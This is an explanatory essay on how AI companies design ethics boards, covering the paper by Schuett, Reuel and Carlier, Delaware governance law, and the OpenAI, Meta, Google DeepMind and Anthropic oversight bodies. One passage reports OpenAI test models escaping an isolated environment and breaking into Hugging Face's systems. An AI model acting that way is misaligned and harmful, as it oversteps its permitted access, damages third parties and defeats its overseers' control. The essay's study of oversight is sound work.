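# How to design an AI ethics board: the design choices of Schuett, Reuel and Carlier

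## The question the paper asks and what it means by an ethics board

An AI ethics board is a group a company sets up to promote ethical behaviour in its work on artificial intelligence. Microsoft created one to advise its leadership. Meta created one to rule on which posts may stay on Facebook and Instagram. Google announced one in 2019 and shut it down a week later. These boards differ in who sits on them, what they may review and whether the company has to follow what they say. In *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023), Schuett, Reuel and Carlier asked which of these differences determine whether a board reduces the risks an AI company creates for society.

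When they wrote the paper, Jonas Schuett and Alexis Carlier worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, and Anka Reuel worked at Stanford University. Before joining GovAI, Schuett advised the UK government on AI regulation and interned on Google DeepMind's public policy team, according to GovAI's *Jonas Schuett* page. Schuett has a law degree, and much of the paper consists of questions a company lawyer would ask.

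The paper has two versions. The authors posted a 21-page preprint on 14 April 2023 and never updated it there. The journal *AI and Ethics* published a substantially revised text, *How to design an AI ethics board* (2024), on 15 February 2024. OpenAI's directors dismissed their chief executive in the ten months between the two versions, and the journal version covers that episode and a new body at Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The authors also changed their definition of an ethics board, and understanding why requires a little background on how companies govern themselves.

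### Who owns, who governs, who manages

Shareholders own a company, a board of directors governs it, and the chief executive and other senior executives run it from day to day. Company law requires a board of directors and gives it power over the whole business, whereas an ethics board is optional.

The usual reference is the law of Delaware, the US state where a majority of Fortune 500 companies have their legal home, according to *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023). Under Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, directors manage the company or direct those who do, and shareholders can normally vote directors out. Directors hire and fire the executives.

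Directors owe the company two duties, which the State of Delaware explains for lay readers in *The Delaware Way*. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the company and its stockholders and to put their own interests aside. They may not have the company break the law for profit. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide and to read critically what management gives them. If most directors have no conflict of interest and they acted carefully and in good faith, a judge will not second-guess their decision, even if it turned out badly. A judge who does examine their care will consider, among other things, whether they sought expert advice. Delaware's statute protects directors who rely in good faith on an expert chosen with reasonable care.

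So the law gives directors a reason to listen to advisers, but it does not require them to weigh harm to outsiders for its own sake. When an ethics board in an ordinary corporation warns of danger to the public, it is advising directors who owe their loyalty to the company and its stockholders. Because courts show restraint, those directors have plenty of room to delay a product out of caution and almost as much room to release it.

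A company's directors delegate some of their most important work to board committees, typically for audit, risk and executive pay. In Delaware, only directors may sit on these committees. An ethics board with outside members is therefore not a board committee, and the directors cannot delegate their powers to it as they can to a risk committee, though the company's charter (its founding document) can distribute powers differently.

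Directors may need another group's advice because they have limited time and depend for information on the managers they are supposed to oversee. In *Closing the Information Gap*, Davis (2019), of Harvard Law School's corporate governance programme, describes directors as part-timers who meet eight to twelve times a year and often have other demanding jobs. Management has a near-monopoly on information about how the company is doing. Most boards have no staff of their own and rely on a company secretary or general counsel who works for management. Davis's extreme example is Nissan under Carlos Ghosn, where board meetings averaged 19 minutes.

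Sikora (2025), in *2025 Inside the Public Company Boardroom*, cites a survey by a US directors' association which found that independent directors now spend more than 300 hours a year on board work, up from fewer than 250 a decade earlier. That is still about six hours a week. Directors' expertise also has not kept pace with technology. Among the roughly 3,000 large US listed companies in Sikora's data, the share of directors who list technological skills has risen by only a few percentage points in recent years.

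Schuett and colleagues base their case for ethics boards on directors' need for independent support. In the preprint, they write that directors need an independent ally inside the company. They first name internal audit, the department that checks whether a company's own controls work, and then offer the ethics board as an extra layer. In the journal version, they write that directors need independent expert advice.

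The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it faces an objection that Davis anticipates to his own remedy. He proposes a permanent staff for directors, and such a staff might end up relying on management. Similarly, an ethics board that sees only what executives choose to send it would give the directors the same information they already get, though it might still help by interpreting that information with more expertise. It closes the gap only if it can find out things that the directors cannot.

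### A broad definition and a narrow one

The preprint defines an ethics board as "a collective body intended to promote an organization's ethical behavior". This excludes a lone chief ethics officer but includes nearly any committee with a good purpose. Because the definition depends on intention, a board that a company founded in earnest and then ignored still qualifies. Whether a board founded for show qualifies depends on motives that outsiders can rarely see.

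The law firm CMS had earlier described such boards by their tasks in a 2018 explainer, *What is an AI ethics board*, including auditing the use of AI, examining research proposals, handling complaints and keeping an inventory of the organisation's AI systems. The firm also wanted the ethics board to answer to another body that could challenge it. An internal ethics board would answer to the board of the whole organisation, and one made up of outsiders would arguably answer to the public through published annual reports. The preprint's definition does not require this.

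In the journal version, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier regarded their first definition as an approximation. They kept it and added "a defining function": an ethics board advises and monitors the company's directors and their committees where ethical standards are concerned or where an ethical question affects the directors' own responsibilities. The advantage of this addition is that the ethics board advises people with real power, since directors set strategy, oversee risk and can replace the chief executive. It also connects the definition to the argument about part-time directors.

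However, it fits the paper's own examples badly. Meta's Oversight Board rules on individual posts, and its decisions go to the platforms. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects some of the company's directors and can remove them. Choosing directors is not advising them, though the power to remove them could be called a severe form of monitoring. Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council recommends whether a particular model should go ahead, which is a decision about projects. Microsoft's Aether committee comes closest, but it advises the company's "leadership", a word that includes executives. The journal version's discussion of advice also allows for advising senior management as well as directors.

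The narrow definition is more naturally read as the authors' view of what an ethics board is best used for in a company than as a test of which bodies count as ethics boards. The broad definition settles which bodies the paper discusses. Although "a defining function" leaves room for other functions, a function that is secondary or missing in most of the leading examples cannot distinguish ethics boards from other bodies.

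Any group that wants influence over a company can learn something from Meta's experience with the Oversight Board's contracts, voting rules and funding. But that experience offers little evidence on whether directors listen to ethical advice, because giving such advice was never the board's main job.

### The research questions and the risks in view

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier ask two research questions: what key design choices AI companies have to make when they set up an ethics board, and how different choices could affect the board's ability to reduce risks from AI. The journal version specifies "societal" risks in the second question. In answer to the first, they identify five groups of choices, which cover the board's responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making and resources.

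Schuett, Reuel and Carlier focus on companies that develop the most advanced AI systems. The preprint lists OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, which it describes as medium-sized research labs, and big technology companies such as Microsoft and Google. The journal version adds Meta. They expect that other companies, such as hardware makers, might also benefit from the analysis, but they do not discuss them.

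Schuett, Reuel and Carlier use a definition of risk from international safety standards, the combination of the probability and severity of harm. They care about harm to large groups of people and to society as a whole, above all threats to life and physical integrity. They are less concerned with a company's own losses from lawsuits or a damaged reputation. They consider harm from both accidents and misuse. The preprint's opening pages give examples of each, including drug-discovery systems that someone could use to design biochemical weapons and the failure of AI that controls a nuclear power plant. The journal version begins with harms closer to daily life, racist and sexist outputs and fake pornographic images, before it turns to biological weapons.

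They also include harms that are very unlikely but very severe. If we multiply probability by severity, a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a million deaths counts as much as a hundred certain deaths. A company that considered only likely harms would overlook the unlikely disaster.

This scope is narrower than the word "ethics" suggests. A board could promote ethical behaviour by seeing that workers are treated fairly or that poor countries benefit from a technology, but neither would count here unless it also reduced the risk of large-scale harm. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier say in the journal version that they set aside what an ethics board might do to bring about good outcomes. A design they favour for preventing catastrophes may therefore not be the best one for other aims, such as protecting free expression, which is a large part of what Meta's Oversight Board deals with.

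### Earlier work

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier found little practical work on how to design an AI ethics board and no discussion of how particular design choices affect risk. Others had written about the purpose of such boards and the difficulties they face. There were also case studies, including Wong and Floridi's review of Meta's Oversight Board and Newman's account of Microsoft's committee.

Schuett and colleagues single out one predecessor, Northeastern University's 2019 white paper *Building Data and AI Ethics Committees*. They call it Accenture's, after the consulting company that published it, though two of its three authors, Ronald Sandler and John Basl, are philosophers at Northeastern. The third, Steven Tiell, worked at Accenture. Schuett and colleagues judge that the white paper lacks breadth and depth, covers only a handful of design considerations, and does not focus on leading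 AI companies or on reducing risk.

The charge about breadth is too harsh. Sandler and colleagues list twenty questions under five headings, from the committee's purpose and guiding values to its membership, powers and procedures. They ask what the quorum should be, whether votes should be open or anonymous, whether some members should have a veto and whether dissenters may publish their own report. They also ask who checks the committee itself, and suggest that outsiders could sit in on its meetings or that someone could submit test cases to it. Schuett and colleagues concede in both versions of their paper that they did not address the oversight of ethics boards, which the older work does discuss.

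The criticism holds up better on depth and focus. Sandler and colleagues decline to recommend any specific form of committee, and they give many of their questions only a paragraph or two. They write for any organisation that handles data, such as a bank or a hospital, and their examples mostly concern privacy, consent and fairness. Their models are committees from science and medicine, especially the institutional review boards that approve research on human subjects in the United States. Research under such a board's jurisdiction cannot begin until the board approves it, and the law requires the review for most of this research. An AI company's ethics board has only the authority the company gives it. Legal structure and the enforceability of decisions therefore matter more for AI companies than for hospitals. The later paper adds the most on these two subjects and on funding and pay.

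### How the authors reach their conclusions

For each design choice, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier list the options, name a company that has used one of them if they know of any, and reason about the likely effects. For example, an ethics board can have permanent or temporary committees, and Meta's Oversight Board has one that sets criteria for selecting cases. Committees add complexity, but a small group decides faster than a large one, so Schuett, Reuel and Carlier expect only larger ethics boards to need them.

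Schuett, Reuel and Carlier run no experiment and compare no outcomes between companies with different boards. It is hard to see how they could have, since there were only a few AI ethics boards to study and these differed in many ways at once. The focus on rare disasters makes measurement harder still. If a board halved a one-in-ten-thousand chance of catastrophe, nobody could detect the effect, because the catastrophe would almost certainly not have happened anyway. They offer informed judgement and mark it as such, with "we expect" and "likely" at many of the points where a conclusion depends on how people in a company would behave. The cases illustrate the reasoning and sometimes reveal a danger, but they cannot establish how often a given design works.

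Schuett, Reuel and Carlier draw four claims from this, which appear in both versions. First, no single design suits every company, because most of the choices depend on circumstances. Second, ethics boards have no function of their own in a company's governance. They mostly support, complement or duplicate what others already do, which the three think is worth the inefficiency when the stakes are high. Third, most of a board's value depends on its members' ability and willingness to pursue its mission. Fourth, procedural details that look like formalities, such as how many members must take part for a vote to count, can significantly affect how well the board works.

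## What an ethics board can be made responsible for

A company setting up an ethics board first has to decide what the board is for. Schuett and colleagues use the word "responsibility" to cover the board's purpose, what it may do and what it must do. The company normally writes these into the board's charter or its more detailed bylaws. The preprint proposes six responsibilities and the journal version proposes five, and three appear in both.

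| Responsibility | Preprint (2023) | Journal version (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Giving advice | To directors | To directors or senior management |
| Overseeing models | Releases and publications | Development and deployment |
| Interpreting ethics principles | Yes | Yes |
| Supporting risk assessments | Yes | Not in the main list |
| Reviewing risk management | Yes | Not in the main list |
| Receiving whistleblowers | Yes | Not in the main list |
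| Acting against extreme risks | No | Yes |
| Selecting directors | No | Yes |

The lists differ because Schuett, Reuel and Carlier changed how they chose tasks. In the preprint, they looked for tasks that could help reduce risk. In the journal version, they listed tasks that existing boards already have and put a few further suggestions in an appendix. This makes the second list more realistic, but the lack of an existing example is weak evidence against a task, because companies may avoid giving a board some tasks to keep it from finding things out.

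### Advice, oversight and principles

An ethics board that advises directors can influence what a company builds long before a product exists. In both versions of their paper, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier suggest that the board could advise on research priorities, commercial strategy, partnerships, and fundraising or mergers. It might push for more safety research, or warn that a new investor who cares mostly about profit will gradually pull the company away from its mission.

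An ethics board's advice only lowers risk if it reaches people who can and will use it. According to the preprint, the ethics board needs a direct channel to the directors, ideally to their risk committee. The directors need enough expertise to understand a warning, and it helps if one executive, such as a chief risk officer, is accountable for acting on it. The directors also have to care about reducing risk. If they mainly want profit or prestige, the ethics board usually cannot force them to act, so advice is likely to be least effective in the companies that need it most.

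An ethics board could also oversee releases, which are closer to the point where harm occurs. It could write a general release strategy, such as structured access, where customers use a model through the company's servers so that the company can check who they are and cut off their access. Another option is staged release, where the company publishes a smaller model first and waits to see whether people misuse it, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. The board could also review individual models and research papers, since published findings can help someone build a weapon. Schuett and colleagues say the effect of this oversight depends on the members' expertise, their resources and whether their decisions are binding.

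Interpreting a company's principles can lead to the same decisions, though it sounds more abstract. One of Google's AI principles was to "be socially beneficial", and an ethics board could rule that releasing an easily misused model would violate it. Such a ruling matters if the company's staff take the principles seriously, but not if the principles exist mainly for publicity. It matters more if the principles are public, because outsiders can then hold the company to them.

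The journal version adds a category, extreme risks, that names a subject rather than a task. A board responsible for extreme risks would still have to advise, review models or assess risks, and would depend on the same conditions. The advantage of naming the subject is that the board has to think about unlikely disasters while the rest of the company is working on the next product.

### One release, step by step

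Suppose a company wants to release a model in four weeks. Its safety team reports to the ethics board that testers asked the model 200 times for help making a dangerous pathogen and got useful help 3 times. A member of the ethics board notices that the testers gave up after a single refusal, whereas a determined user would rephrase and try again. The ethics board pays an outside firm to attack the model for two weeks, and the firm gets useful help in 40 of 200 attempts. The ethics board recommends that the company delay the release, repair the safeguards and then open the model only to customers it has checked. The directors agree and order the delay.

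This can go wrong at every step. Members without technical expertise may find 3 in 200 reassuring. If the report arrives three days before the launch, they can do little more than check that it looks complete. Without a budget, they cannot hire the outside firm. Management might send a summary that leaves out how the testers worked. Even if the ethics board does everything right, the directors can release the model, because the board's recommendation is not binding.

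These weaknesses compound. Suppose the ethics board must get the full report in time, spot the problem, get an outside test done and persuade the directors, and has an 80% chance of doing each. If these chances are independent, it succeeds only about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). A company that improves only one of them, for example by recruiting famous experts, will gain less than it might expect.

### Does the work need doing twice?

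An ethics board that supports risk assessments would supplement the work of the people who already test models at most AI companies. Schuett and colleagues suggest in the preprint that it could point out missing hazards, comment on estimates of likelihood and severity, try to get around a safety filter or commission an outside audit. A board that reviews risk management would look at the company's procedures instead of a particular model. It would read policies, interview the staff responsible and report weaknesses to the directors' risk committee.

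Schuett, Reuel and Carlier accept much of the objection that safety teams and internal audit already do this work. They expect an ethics board's review to add limited value at a company with an internal audit department, though it could add a lot at a company without one. They also doubt that most ethics board members would have the right expertise, or that part-time members would have enough time. They again reply that high stakes justify a second layer of review.

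They then raise a problem with their own reply, which is that other teams might rely on the ethics board and assess risks less thoroughly. This would be especially harmful if the board can do only quick plausibility checks.

A hypothetical example shows how easily this could happen. Suppose a safety team misses 10 of every 100 dangerous flaws, and an ethics board's quick check misses 80% of the flaws that reach it. If the team stays as careful as before, 8 flaws get past both. If the team relaxes and misses 30, then 24 get past both, which is worse for the company than the 10 it would have missed without the board. The board's benefit disappears once the team misses 12.5 flaws per 100 instead of 10. The calculation also assumes that the two groups make independent mistakes, which is optimistic if the board reads only the safety team's report.

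The preprint's remedy is to communicate expectations clearly and create the right incentives. For example, a company could require the safety team to sign off on its own conclusions before the ethics board sees them. But the board is most useful as a second check when it examines something the safety team did not.

An ethics board can be made responsible for receiving reports from whistleblowers. In the preprint's example, an engineer finds a severe safety flaw, but the research lead wants to release the model anyway and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. The board could take the case to the directors or advise the engineer on how to get legal help. Employees might trust the board more than they trust other departments if it is independent of management. Because the board belongs to the company or has a contract with it, the engineer could also share information that would be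 dangerous to make public.

Employees have to know about this channel and trust it, and at least one board member needs relevant experience. Schuett and colleagues call the role "very promising" but warn that it could easily make things worse. A board that revealed an employee's name to management would do real damage. But this responsibility best addresses the directors' dependence on what managers tell them, and unfortunately the journal version dropped it from its main list.

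### Google DeepMind and Microsoft

The internal boards that the journal version described in February 2024 mostly give recommendations. Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council recommends whether a model should go ahead, can recommend safety conditions for it, and helps uphold the company's AI principles. It works with an AGI Safety Council, which deals with extreme risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. The preprint named an older DeepMind body, the Institutional Review Committee, which played a key part in the release of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

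Microsoft's AETHER Committee (AI, Ethics and Effects in Engineering and Research) is less involved in individual releases than DeepMind's council, so it is less well placed to stop a particular model. Besides advising leadership, it has working groups on fairness, explanation, reliability and safety, how people work with AI, and good engineering practice. It regularly invites engineers to these groups, which gives it a source of information besides formal reports. It is better placed than the council to change how engineers build later models.

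### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more power. In September 2024 the company announced that the committee would become an independent committee of directors with the authority to delay a release over safety concerns. Its chair was Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, and its other members were Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman.

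The committee's powers became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, under the control of a nonprofit. The attorneys general of Delaware and California attached conditions. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) sets out the main ones:

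- The committee stays with the nonprofit and oversees safety and security in both the development and the deployment of models.
- It can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it.
- Its chair may not be a director of the company, but may attend all meetings of the company's directors and receives the information they regularly get.
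- On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and not the financial interests of stockholders.

The committee counts as an ethics board under the preprint's broad definition, but it fits the journal version's narrower one poorly, because it consists of directors instead of advising them. Not For Private Gain, an advocacy campaign that criticised the reorganisation, points out in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) that the nonprofit's directors and the company's directors are almost entirely the same people. This weakens the argument that the nonprofit's directors now monitor the company's. The campaign also notes that the committee's earlier powers are apparently set out in a September 2024 document that OpenAI has not published.

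The committee has used its power. In a later report, Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes Kolter's May 2026 testimony in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Kolter said that the committee had twice formally asked for a delay, that its requests for more data had held up other models, and that nobody had pushed back. This is good evidence that a safety body can slow down a leading AI company, though it would be stronger if outsiders knew which models the committee delayed, for how long, and what the company changed in the meantime.

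On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, about 700 AI agents took part. OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that it did not need to stop. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company patched it and resumed testing three days later. OpenAI realised that its models were behind the attack only after Hugging Face made the attack public.

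A board that reviewed only releases would have had nothing to review, because the harm happened during testing. The journal version's wording is therefore better than the preprint's, because it covers development as well as deployment. OpenAI's committee already had this broader remit. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the warning signs, or whether it acted on them. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee the investigation.

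The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it had staff of its own. On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues from other states wrote directly to Altman and did not mention the committee. They told OpenAI to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers and stop running tests of this kind until it could do so safely.

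Paul Christiano, who helped to develop a standard method for training language models on human feedback, joined the committee in September. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also asked outsiders to judge OpenAI by behaviour they can verify. The committee is still hard to judge by that standard. Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents, according to a report in Ukrainian by Сизов (2026), *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*.

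On 28 September OpenAI held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, attributes this to concerns from the company's researchers, which is a reason not to count it as a third delay by the committee. OpenAI's head of safety systems said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". If the researchers' warning was enough, the safety teams held the model back without help from another layer of oversight.

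### Tasks for outsiders

State laws now require some of the work that the preprint would give to an ethics board. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

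The Illinois law weakens the case for giving an ethics board the same review, because a legally required outside auditor is harder to dismiss than a board the company can dissolve. But legal duties can also lead companies to promise less. OpenAI faces penalties under SB 53 if it breaks the framework it published to comply with that law. Not For Private Gain complains that this framework is weaker than OpenAI's older one and largely covers released models, while the older one also covers models used internally. An ethics board could still ask about the risks that the newer framework leaves out.

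The companies may also hand some tasks to a shared body. In September 2026, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch one by early 2027, without government oversight. They tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, it is modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates US brokerage firms. The new authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors.

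A shared body could compare companies, which no single company's ethics board can do. A company that delayed a risky model would also worry less about falling behind if its rivals had to meet the same standard. This depends on which companies have to join and what happens to those that refuse. The planners have not said what enforcement powers the body would have. They have also not decided whether it would test models itself, according to 李's Chinese summary of the reporting, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The first round of evaluations would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models.

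## Legal form and whether the company has to obey

Whether directors have to follow an ethics board's advice depends largely on the board's legal form. An external board is a separate legal entity, such as a nonprofit organisation, while an internal board consists of the company's own employees. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier say in both versions of their paper that an external board is more independent but an internal board can get information more easily.

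### Independence and access

The members of an external board do not depend on the company's managers for their careers, so they can more easily put the public's interest ahead of the company's. Setting one up also makes a company's promise more believable, because the company gives up some control. An external board could work for several companies, learn from each and spread its costs among them. But in the preprint, Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to want one, because companies dislike giving up control. An external board would also need longer to get information and to learn how the company works. In the journal version, they add that the board's contract with the company would probably stay private, so outsiders could not check what the company had promised.

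Employees on an internal board know whom to ask and can learn a good deal without a formal request, but they can usually only make recommendations. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks of models and proposes safeguards, but the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

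Managers can also get rid of internal critics. The journal version's main example is Google, which dismissed Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, two senior AI ethics researchers, after they voiced concerns about a lack of diversity. The journal version dates both dismissals to 2021, but Gebru left in December 2020, and Google described her departure as a resignation. Gebru and Mitchell led a research team, not an ethics board, so the case shows the risk to individual employees who speak up. The journal version's other example, Twitter's dismissal of several members of its Ethical AI team in 2022, is closer to closing a whole board.

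A company can easily dissolve an ethics board that is not a separate legal entity, even if all its members are outsiders. Google's 2019 council was set up this way, and Google closed it as easily as it could have closed an internal committee. Such a board can also share a weakness of external boards, because its members lack an employee's access to the company.

An external board's lack of information is easier to fix. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier suggest that some members could act as liaisons and attend the meetings of a research project or of the directors. A contract can also give the board a right to information.

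### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board is an external board set up through a trust and a limited liability company (LLC). Meta funds a purpose trust, which serves a stated purpose instead of named beneficiaries, and appoints its trustees. The trust funds the LLC, which the trustees manage. The trustees also appoint the board's members, who sign contracts with the LLC, not Meta.

Because of these layers, Meta does not employ the members and cannot simply fire one whose ruling it dislikes. It still has some influence because it chooses the trustees and provides the money.

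Meta has agreed to comply with the Oversight Board's rulings on whether a post stays up or comes down, unless doing so would break the law. If the board recommends a change to Meta's rules, Meta must respond publicly but may refuse. In May 2021 the board upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump but ruled that the company could not leave it indefinite, and gave it six months to decide on a proper penalty. A month later, Facebook set the suspension at two years. In January 2025 Meta announced the end of its US fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful conduct. The board could not stop these changes, but in April it criticised Meta for announcing them hastily.

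Most of the binding rulings were easy for Meta to follow, because restoring a post doesn't delay a product or lose a customer. Meta's compliance is therefore weak evidence that an AI company would obey a board that told it to hold back its best model for three months while its rivals released theirs. General rules about what a company builds and releases matter more for societal risk than single cases do, and the Oversight Board can only make recommendations about general rules.

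### Would a court make the company comply?

In the preprint, Schuett and colleagues write that an external board's decisions can be binding if both sides agree to this in a contract. The contract could include penalties, and it could let the company's directors override a decision, for example if they reach the same voting majority as the ethics board. But Schuett and colleagues concede that the ethics board cannot force the company to comply, and that the worst legal consequence for the company is liability for breaking the contract. They name Meta's Oversight Board as the only ethics board that could make binding decisions.

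In the journal version, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier use a stricter test, under which a decision is enforceable only if the company is legally obliged to follow it and the ethics board can take legal action to make it comply. They argue that rights under company law typically meet this test but contracts typically don't, because a company that breaks a contract only has to pay compensation. A company can grant such rights through a special class of stock or by amending its charter, though they knew of no ethics board that had received its rights through a charter amendment alone. In Delaware the two routes overlap, because a company creates a class of stock in its charter.

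So Schuett, Reuel and Carlier changed their minds about contracts less than their new vocabulary suggests. They added an alternative to contracts but did not fully adjust the rest of the paper. The journal version still lists the power to bind the company by contract as the first advantage of external boards, and only later warns that such contracts may be hard to enforce. If a company that breaks such a contract typically only has to pay compensation, most of this advantage disappears.

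The compensation might also be tiny. An ethics board loses no revenue when a company releases a dangerous model, so a court would struggle to find a loss to compensate. The contractual penalties suggested in the preprint may not help, because American courts generally refuse to enforce a penalty that is out of proportion to the loss the parties could have expected.

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier are probably too pessimistic about what a court can order. Courts in the United States and England normally award money for a broken contract, but they can order a party to do what it promised, which is called specific performance, if money would be inadequate. In 2001 a Delaware court ordered Tyson Foods to go through with its purchase of the meat packer IBP. In Germany, performance is the normal remedy.

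An ethics board would have a reasonable case for such an order because nobody can put a price on its loss. The case would be stronger if the company agreed in the contract that money would be an inadequate remedy, since Delaware courts give weight to such clauses. The order would be easiest to get if the promise were simple, such as not to release a model without the board's approval. Courts are more reluctant to enforce a vague promise to act responsibly, or one they would have to supervise for years. A contract is therefore less certain than a right attached to shares, but it can be worth more than the journal version implies.

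### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

In 2023 Anthropic amended its charter to create Class T stock, a class of shares that only its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds and that lets the trust elect and remove some of the company's directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trust would at first choose one of five directors, then two and finally three, as time passed or the company raised more money. They were outside lawyers for Anthropic on the design, so their article is informed but hardly neutral.

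Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust, like the one behind Meta's Oversight Board, but its five trustees choose directors and do not rule on models. Anthropic expected the trust to deal with long-range issues, for example by ensuring that the company's leaders have reasons to check future models for catastrophic risks instead of racing to be first. It did not expect the trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy.

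The trustees also have unusually good access for outsiders. According to Morley and colleagues, they can request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company may refuse in some cases, for example to protect confidential customer information or avoid clearly unreasonable effort. The trustees also receive advance notice of certain major actions. These include the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong. With enough notice, the trustees could ask their directors to stop the transfer.

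Anthropic's directors chose the first trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, but they have to consult the company's directors and chief executive about appointments. The first five included Paul Christiano, who became a director of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September 2026. By October 2026 only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, remained from the original group, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The other trustees at that point were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, and one seat was empty.

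If the trustees neglected their purpose, someone would have to take them to court. Morley and colleagues write that the company can do this, as can groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough. These are the parties whose interests the trustees are supposed to balance against everyone else's. Morley and colleagues do not list the public, which the trust is meant to protect, among those who can sue.

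### After the share offering

Anthropic became a publicly traded company on 19 November 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the draft prospectus it filed in October, sets out five classes of stock:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Strategic partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
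| E | Employees other than the co-founders | On certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |

The trust elects four of the seven directors, according to Stokel-Walker. With their 50.1%, the founders decide who fills the other three seats and most other questions put to stockholders. Lichtenberg explains that if the founders cannot reach a majority on how to vote, their share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the public's. The founders' share lapses once their joint company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, but the trust's share has no expiry date.

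Anthropic kept its promise that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. In April 2026 it announced that directors appointed by the trust made up a majority, as Kingston, a business ethics professor, notes. But Jay Kreps, one of the trust's four appointees, resigned in May, and loops found that the trust still had not filled the seat as of 7 October. This left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. For about five months, the trust had the right to a majority but did not have one, though it could have restored it by filling the seat.

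### Is the trust powerful?

In the journal version, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier call the trust's design "highly commendable", because its power is enforceable and few companies would accept such a constraint. They are right about the election of directors, since the trust would have a strong case in court if Anthropic refused to seat a director whom the trust had elected. But the trust has no comparable right to stop a release. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), Anthropic states in the prospectus that neither the trust nor its trustees have authority over day-to-day management or strategy.

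In October, Theo Francis of the Wall Street Journal described the trust as opaque and able to block important decisions, in an article that appeared in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). Given the limits in the prospectus, the trust would have to block decisions largely through the directors, who have their own legal duties and might disagree with the trustees. The trustees could then replace the directors, but that takes longer than releasing a model, which a company can do in a day.

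The charge of opacity is well founded. As of early October, Anthropic had published neither the trust agreement nor a separate voting agreement to which the trust appears to be a party, so outsiders can't judge the constraints these agreements impose. As loops points out, the voting agreement might even commit the trust to appoint directors in certain ways.

A more serious objection is that others can remove the trust's power. Morley and colleagues describe three ways to amend the arrangement:

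- The trustees and the stockholders can agree on a change.
- The trustees and the directors can agree on one, but only until the trust has the power to elect a majority.
- A supermajority of stockholders can act without the trustees' consent, and the size of this supermajority rises over time.

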